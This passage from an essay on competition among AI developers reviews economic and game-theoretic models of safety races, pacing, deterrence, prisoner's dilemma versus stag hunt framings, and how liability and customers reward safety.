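| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

When the teams are exactly level, the smallest cut in safety is enough to win, so each keeps cutting until it has no precautions left. Two shops that sell the same product can push each other's prices down to cost in the same way.

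By this logic, the small gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are bad for safety. But the model can't be used to estimate how bad, because it measures a lead by how much safety a developer would have to give up to gain the same advantage, and nobody knows how to convert a two-point lead on a test index into that measure. If skipping safety work saves a developer very little time, even a small lead on the index could be a large one in the model.

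### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum *µ* equally likely. A high *µ* means that capability matters more than risk-taking. With *n* teams, the most capable team leads the second by *µ*/(*n* + 1) on average. If *µ* is 2, the lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Adding teams therefore tends to shrink the lead.

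What the teams know also matters. This table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race. Most likely it wouldn't, so the cut adds danger for little gain. A team that knows it is 0.1 behind knows exactly how large a cut would put it in front. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong, and the strongest team wins.

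Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk because a low-capability winner becomes less likely. Full information can also be safer than private information if enmity and *µ* are both low. A later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager gives nearly the opposite result about information. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. So the danger of public leaderboards is much less certain than the danger of a narrow lead.

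### When bringing rivals level helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total performance. A disaster harms every firm.

Their results depend mostly on *θ*, which measures how much harder an AI becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of nine to one, and doubles its AI's performance without spending more on safety. If *θ* is 1, the odds halve and the chance falls to 82%. If *θ* is 0, the chance stays at 90%. If *θ* is −1, better performance makes the AI safer, and the chance rises to 95%.

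They then consider two firms, one twice as productive as the other, and a government that can halve the price of computing power for either. When *θ* is high, helping the weaker firm does more harm than helping the stronger one, because near-equal firms compete by cutting corners. At the highest values of *θ*, helping neither is best. When *θ* is low, helping the weaker firm can be better, because both firms are then willing to invest in safety and the greater danger is that a firm left far behind will cut corners to stay in the race.

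However, the case for making rivals more evenly matched is fairly narrow. It applies when every firm's AI can cause a disaster. If only the winner's AI can, helping the stronger firm is better unless *θ* is below −1.

The effect of a wider gap also depends on its size. A small subsidy to one of two equal firms can lower safety, but a subsidy so large that nobody can compete with the recipient pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards 100%. Subsidizing the more careful firm can also lower safety if that firm is only somewhat more careful than its rival, because the rival may cut more safety than the careful firm adds. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many different settings, so the patterns are not proven to hold in every case.

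### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

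They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to make them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

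In a simplified example with invented numbers, success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Building AGI is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 to a firm without rivals, so it wouldn't try. If five equal firms are racing, each has a one in five chance of winning, which is worth 8, and an expected loss of 60 from disaster, for a total of −52. If one firm quits and the danger stays the same, it gives up the 8 but still faces the loss of 60. Each firm therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

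More danger doesn't stop such a race if it threatens every firm equally. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which treats AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, the race stops only if a firm has to bear the losses from the ruin it causes.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of those resources into safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources can make AGI less safe. A government that limits computing power to slow the race could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

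### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper that the economist Li Gan released in November 2026, tries to quantify the race from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. Each lab always puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

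Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces danger by some minimum amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. He measures danger by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period.

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is 0.25 percentage points, which reflects only the labs' impatience to earn their profits. For a racing lab it is about 8.3, made up as follows:

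- The same impatience accounts for 0.25.
- Another 0.5 comes from the hazard externality. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times as much danger to be removed.
- The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for commercial leadership, since a month's delay makes a lab less likely to win it.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
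|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are his. Under the full common rule, capability research nearly stops, but the labs still finish because their available computing power doubles every six months.

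Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

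Much of this depends on Gan's assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore predicts how much racing labs would slow down if someone removed the incentives to race, not that they would take 18 months.

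If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Delay also helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Otherwise, slowing down only exposes everyone to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

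### Restraint by one lab

When one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring, because the other two labs can still win the prize.

In their more optimistic work on AGI, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a firm's competitors to slow down if it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small change by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His main case lies exactly on the boundary. The two models therefore differ on how rivals respond to restraint, and neither paper tests this on real companies.

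Full openness works much better in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without an agreement. No lab can get ahead, so the race disappears. Each lab also takes into account all the danger its research creates, because that research advances all the labs together.

These labs are exactly equal in capability, which would mean no safety at all in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But here a lab gains nothing from extra speed, because its rivals get every advance immediately. Near-equal capability is much less dangerous in this case than when a small effort can put one developer ahead.

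Real AI development is somewhere in between. Knowledge spreads quickly, but open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by about four months. With the contest strength Gan chose, a four-month head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 40%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%. Faster copying would weaken the incentive to race by shortening the head start. Gan adds that labs keep some research private and that published findings also reach foreign competitors, which his model leaves out.

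### People in a race game

The models assume that developers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) studied what people actually do, using participants recruited online and paired as rival companies.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and the two shared it if they were level.

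A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 90%, a winner that had been unsafe in one round out of nine faced a 10% risk.

Players in the game have the same temptation to undercut each other as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If both players choose safe in all nine rounds of a race, each gets 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even with the 90% maximum.

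Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two sets of hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%. Both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Players' attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, also didn't predict what they did.

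The main findings come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. The regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In the simpler regressions, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds of an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

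The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one of the two full regressions (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose unsafe.

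Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less careful. It also didn't include a shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment offers some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, but it doesn't test whether a narrow lead reduces safety.

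In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models as players, with up to five in a race, and found no common strategy among the models. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, although a simple reading of the theory suggests they would. This is weak evidence against the theory, because some models that could recite the rules still made mistakes tracking the race or calculating payoffs.

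### One prize, a fixed trade-off and no reward for safety

The formal models may make the race look worse than it is, mainly because they assume there is only one prize. Like the same assumption in older patent-race models, this fits AI only loosely, since the runners-up also earn money. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is low when second place is valuable. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2 if enmity is 0.5, but complete safety if enmity is 0.1.

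Gan's results are similarly sensitive. In his model, the prize makes up half of what is at stake for the labs. If it makes up a quarter and nothing else changes, the computing power they put into capability research falls from 50% to about 8% of their total, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize makes up three-quarters, they put as much computing power as they can into capability research.

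*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. Developers can also make the prize smaller by promising in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms that make this promise. A firm that would have to give away much of what it won has less reason to cut safety to win.

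On the other hand, the belief that only one developer can win is enough to cause a race, even if it is false. If developers expect AI research to become self-accelerating, each may think the next lead will be permanent, even though earlier leads lasted only weeks.

The models also fix how much speed a team gives up for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety a team adds lowers its score by one unit, however safe the team already is. In practice, some precautions slow development by almost nothing, and some improve the product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Their model allows for this when *θ* is negative.

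When safety research becomes more productive, developers can use some of the improvement to go faster, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. If safety research in Gan's model becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. Labs also speed up if they all have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. They put all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk is still 54%. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in this model it wouldn't stop labs from speeding up.

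Gan's labs can leave customers nothing only because they don't value the income from serving them. In his model and Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers value safety only because it prevents disaster. Customers who pay for safety would give even a developer in a close race a reason to keep some of it. In most of the models, developers also choose their speed or safety only once. Companies that watch each other over several years can instead make their restraint depend on what their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

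Armstrong and colleagues may overstate how careful a leading developer would be. In their model, speed matters only for beating rivals, so a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution. A real leader also earns money sooner by releasing sooner. Jensen and colleagues find that a huge subsidy to one firm brings almost complete safety, but they note that this isn't strictly true if the firm values having advanced AI early. A developer without close rivals would have less reason to cut safety, but it could still be in a hurry.

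## When rivals hold back without an agreement

In two economic models from 2026 in which firms respond to each other over time, competition sometimes leads them to hold back without a contract.

### A leader that waits

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

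Until then, a firm's profit rises by *a* for each unit of its own capability and falls by *b* for each unit of its rival's. Because *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when both advance by the same amount.

If both firms always race, the gap between them never changes. Fudenberg and Koh compare this with a pattern in which the leader gives way:

1. The firm that is behind goes at full speed.
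2. The leader may race a little way past the safety line, but then it pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. If it is exactly on the line, it moves along it at speed *g*.
3. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety research if they are slightly above the line, and then both advance at *g*.

This pattern, called pacing, makes the firms equally capable and equally careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly matched teams were the most dangerous because a small cut in safety was enough to win. Here, a firm that starts racing can't win outright, and its rival can respond by racing too. A credible threat to do so keeps both firms on the safety line whenever they earn more if both pace than if both race.

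### How much danger it takes

The danger of racing determines which pattern is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce a racing firm's expected profits as much as the rising risk it faces. They compare this rate with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Below it, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*a*, the growth that a leader gives up when it alone slows from full speed to *g*. Above it, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and lasting restraint are both equilibria.

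In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts on the safety line with a lead of 0.1, so if it slows to *g*, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the leader's expected future profits, discounted to the present, for each unit of profit it earns now. Fudenberg and Koh give the figures for racing at once and for slowing down only temporarily at a hazard of 0.9, and the rest follow from their formulas.

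| Effective hazard | Race at once | Slow down until level, then both race | Slow down until level, then both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm benefits from slowing down only if its rival will also slow down after catching up, rather than keep racing. The technology, the profits and the danger are the same in both cases, so whether the firms race depends on what they expect of each other.

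At 0.3, the leader does best by racing whatever happens afterwards. Two level firms would also earn more from a permanent race than from pacing, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down even if someone offered to enforce it. Low risk therefore leads to racing, which can still be bad for the public because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses.

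The risk of disaster would have to be large to restrain firms in a fast-growing industry. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow 20% a year faster than pacing does. The chance of disaster would then have to be about 17% a year to cancel the gain, since 1.2 times an 83% chance of survival is roughly 1. Few developers would estimate the risk from their current work to be anywhere near that high.

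Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing more likely. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far firms are above the safety line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Disagreement about the danger could also prevent restraint, because one optimistic firm is enough to start a race. In the example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 would rather race than pace alongside its rival. A leader that puts it at 0.9 then does best to race too, because its payoff is 0.345 if it races and 0.340 if it doesn't. This problem doesn't arise in the model because both firms know the true risk.

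### Too far ahead of safety

A firm that pauses stays in danger until safety research catches up with the models it has already built. The further those models are ahead of that research, the longer the firm has to wait, without growth and still exposed to disaster, before it benefits from the pause.

Racing firms can soon pass the point where they would still stop and wait. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the line and the other numbers stay the same, two firms that are level with each other will wait only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the line. If they race from the line, they pass that point in an eighth of a unit of time. After that they race forever, although pacing from the start would have earned them more. A firm with a lead has an extra reason to keep going, because it would also lose its lead by pausing.

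Whether AI developers will hold back therefore depends partly on how far today's models are above such a line, if they are above it at all. Nobody can measure this, and developers that disagree about it could also disagree about whether it is too late to pause.

### Models that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model. A firm can pretend to pace while racing in secret for the length of the delay. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm can keep the lead it has built.

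With a constant hazard of 0.9, honest pacing is worth 0.400 to a firm that starts level on the safety line. Secretly racing is worth 0.377 if the delay is 0.25 units of time and 0.410 if it is 1. The two are equal at a delay of about 0.61, and pacing breaks down at longer delays. Pacing can survive any delay if the danger is above the upper cutoff, but it breaks down at every delay, however short, if the danger is below the lower cutoff.

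Developers use models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI's staff probably did with GPT-6 Astra. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track its internal progress. The firm would give up the option of cheating, but its rival would have less reason to fear cheating and race preemptively.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop. The danger comes from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's capability were frozen. A firm that stops then knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

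Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study this suspicion in a case where a sensible firm would rather stop immediately if its rival did. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, the chance that two sensible firms race forever becomes very small.

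At moderate levels of trust, learning somewhat sooner whether a rival has stopped could prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, so each firm would rather stop second. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument about immediate observation also works for more than two firms. The pacing model has only two firms, and a third would probably make pacing harder because a leader that waits would have to trust and watch two rivals. The model also leaves out spillovers between firms. If rivals can copy the leader, it has less of a lead to lose by waiting and might be more willing to pause.

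### Learning from a rival's accident

A developer may also hold back so that a rival takes the risk first. Choi and colleagues study two firms that each have an AI product and don't know whether it is safe. A firm can deploy the product in the first of two periods, which reveals whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. Or it can spend the first period on testing, which catches only some unsafe products, and deploy in the second. A firm that deploys alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later.

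In a numerical example of the model, a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the whole market, an unsafe one costs the firm 1, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that deploys alone in the first period can expect to lose 0.1 in that period. Testing is perfect, so the firms learn nothing from early deployment that they wouldn't learn by waiting. If both products are safe, a firm that deployed first has 80% of the market in the second period instead of 50%, which is worth an extra 0.3.

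The average value of this advantage depends on how similar the technologies are. If they are unrelated, both products are safe about 20% of the time, and the advantage is worth 0.06. If they are identical, both products are safe 45% of the time, and the advantage is worth 0.135. Because 0.135 is more than the expected loss of 0.1, each firm then deploys early whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if neither did.

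With unrelated technologies, 0.06 is too little to make a firm deploy alone. But if both deploy, they share the market and its losses, and each expects to lose only 0.05. Each firm therefore deploys early if it expects its rival to, and otherwise waits. When both deploy early, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by fear of missing out. They find that such races greatly widen the range of conditions in which competition leads to premature deployment.

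Similar technology can also have the opposite effect, because a firm then learns more about its own product from a rival's accident. Suppose the technologies are identical, the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, tests catch 70% of unsafe products, and a firm that goes first keeps 60% of the market. The table shows a firm's expected profit over both periods.

| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
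|---|---|---|
| **Firm deploys early** | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.160 | 0.047 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait. Each gets 0.047, less than half of what it would get if both deployed early.

Choi and colleagues find three regimes as the danger grows. The figures below assume that a firm that goes first keeps 75% of the market and that an accident costs a firm as much as it would earn from a safe product in one period.

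| Chance that a product is unsafe | What competition can cause |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Both firms deploy early when they should wait |
| 60% to 73% | One or both firms wait when they should deploy early |
| Above 73% | Nothing, because nobody deploys early even if the firms cooperate |

Competition doesn't always have these effects within a regime, because they also depend on how good the tests are and how similar the technologies are. The percentages are high because an accident costs the firm little. If an accident cost nine times as much, the firm would expect a first-period loss from deploying once the danger exceeded 10%.

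"Should" in this table refers to the firms' combined profits. If an accident would do great harm to the public and the two periods matter equally, society is better off when nobody deploys early. In the middle regime, competition makes firms more cautious than they would be if they planned their releases together, and under these conditions the extra caution benefits everyone except the firms.

The incentive to wait applies only to accidents that the rival and the rest of the industry survive. A firm can learn from a competitor whose product leaked data or gave dangerous medical advice, but waiting doesn't help if the competitor's product causes a disaster that ruins them all. The model also assumes that a single period of use reveals whether a product is safe. A flaw that stays hidden for years would give the waiting firm false confidence.

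### AI systems that check one another

Some people hope that AI systems will hold one another back even if companies don't. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, they told the journalist Steven Levy that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse. Altman said that most people are good and together contain the few who aren't, and he thought that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

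The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if everyone can use the latest designs, the most careless developer sets the pace because it will be the first to use them fully. He also pointed out that a balance needs systems of similar strength. If AI quickly goes from below human ability to far above it, the first system to do so may have no equal to check it.

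Near-equal capability answers Alexander's second objection but not the first. It also doesn't guarantee that the systems fail independently. If they learned from similar data by similar methods, or from one another through distillation, they may share a flaw, and then the system meant to catch the flaw has it too. Altman's comparison also assumes that most AI systems will be good, which is what safety researchers are trying to achieve.

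In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg made a related argument for open-weight models in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and large institutions will be able to use their greater computing power to check bad actors.

Zuckerberg's argument holds only where more computing power gives the defender an advantage. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built are a counterexample. The defenders had already found and repaired the flaws, but users were still vulnerable because updates take time to reach them, and a stronger defensive model wouldn't have changed that. The problem could be worse in biology, where designing a vaccine is only the first step in protecting billions of people. The argument is more convincing for threats that defenders can fix centrally and quickly, such as a flaw in a company's own servers.

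### Restraint through threatened sabotage

Governments might restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to damage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are easy to sabotage, for example through cyberattacks, so a state that seeks a dominant lead has to expect its rivals to disable its project. Hendrycks et al. think this situation may soon exist and that careful management could make it stable.

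The threat of sabotage works better than nuclear deterrence as a model for AI in that sabotage takes place before the rival's system is finished. A common argument against the nuclear comparison is that a state can't retaliate once its rival has a controllable superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is difficult because several conditions have to hold at the same time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists clear red lines that rivals can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do so. Security at the main projects also has to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and break in. A developer that protects itself better against theft therefore weakens the deterrent. Governments also may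 not develop methods of sabotage in time.

Even if deterrence works between states, it doesn't restrain companies in the same country, because they can't legally attack each other's data centres. And governments that announce red lines and let each other monitor them are close to coordinating.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

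Many supporters of racing describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a state a few months behind might never catch up, so the temptation to break an arms-control treaty would be too great. Some people who fear the race describe it the same way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the only equilibrium is for every developer to accelerate, even though all of them would be better off if they coordinated to hold back. It adds that fear makes the race worse, because developers see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible, distant one.

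*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that whether rivals hold back without an agreement depends on the chance of disaster. To illustrate the essay's model, suppose the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, each side is equally likely to win if both build, each side loses 90 in a disaster, and neither gains or loses anything if neither builds.

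| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does best to match what it expects its rival to do, so the game is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and building yields −10. If the rival builds, building yields −18 and holding back yields −26. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% here, where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from disaster.

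The essay answers a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. That would be right if disaster were only as bad as winning is good. For someone who thinks disaster is much worse than that, restraint becomes possible at a much lower chance of disaster. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how risky it is to trust the rival.

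Economist David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), arguing that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Suppose AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, it costs 10 to deploy, and there is a 60% chance that it is safe. If each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect −350 and the follower −400. If each would lose 10,000, they can expect −3,950 and −4,000. The leader is 50 better off in both cases because both sides face the same expected loss from a catastrophe. Tan thinks nuclear war is different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't strike either.

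Concern about safety can even speed up Tan's race. If a developer believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 55% chance, a potential loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe adds 50 to its gain from going first, and a potential loss of 10,000 adds 500. The developers most worried about catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race, as long as they believe their own systems are more likely to be safe than their rivals'.

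The essay's argument differs from Tan's mainly in what a developer should expect of its rival. Tan compares being first with being second, so somebody always deploys. In the table above, this means comparing "both build" with "only the rival builds", and building is better at both levels of danger. Tan makes a similar point about a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint can be stable if the danger is great enough. He writes that the study describes the choice before a race begins, while his own model describes a race already under way.

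Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that one side's restraint can't reduce or delay the danger. If a leader can postpone the danger by waiting, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, then waiting and proceeding carry different risks, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out when the leader compares them. Such a delay seems more realistic when the leader is well ahead of its rivals. When several developers are close to the same dangerous capability, one developer's pause achieves little, so Tan's assumption is closer to the truth. Near-equal capability then makes it both more important and harder for developers to expect restraint from one another.

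The dispute also leaves out cases where the companies prefer to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, if there were no setbacks, two players who always chose the unsafe option would earn 68 units, compared with 59 for two who always chose the safe one. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The game became a dilemma only when the maximum risk of a setback passed about 13%. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in a deadlock below the lower cutoff, where a pact to slow down would reduce profits for both.

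Industry leaders describe something closer to a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make while nobody expects every competitor to pause. But if they are sincere, the main obstacle is doubt about what rivals will do, and evidence could reduce that doubt.

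That makes secrecy especially harmful. Between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, firms that can see each other's progress are in something like a stag hunt, and pacing can last. If each firm can hide its progress for long enough, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the profits and the danger are the same. Both would still earn more by pacing together, but each would do better to cheat.

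## How customers, liability and reputation reward safety

A developer that doesn't trust its rivals to hold back may still have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers may pay more for a safer model, courts may make the developer pay for harm, and staff may leave a company they consider reckless. The strength of these incentives depends mostly on who would bear the harm.

### Who bears the harm

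*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers bear the harm when they follow a model's bad advice. When a model reproduces a copyrighted text, the harm falls on the author, who can sue. Other harms, such as a major disaster or a gradual loss of trust in online sources, affect almost everyone. Askell and colleagues note that it may be difficult to hold any one company liable for such widespread harm.

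As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer can buy three safeguards for $20 million each.

| Who would bear the harm | Expected harm prevented | Gain to the developer | Worth buying for profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, who can see the difference | $50 million | $50 million in sales | Yes |
| Identifiable third parties | $50 million | $30 million if it is liable for 60% of the harm, $15 million if for 30% | Only at 60% |
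| Everyone | $100 million | $5 million | No |

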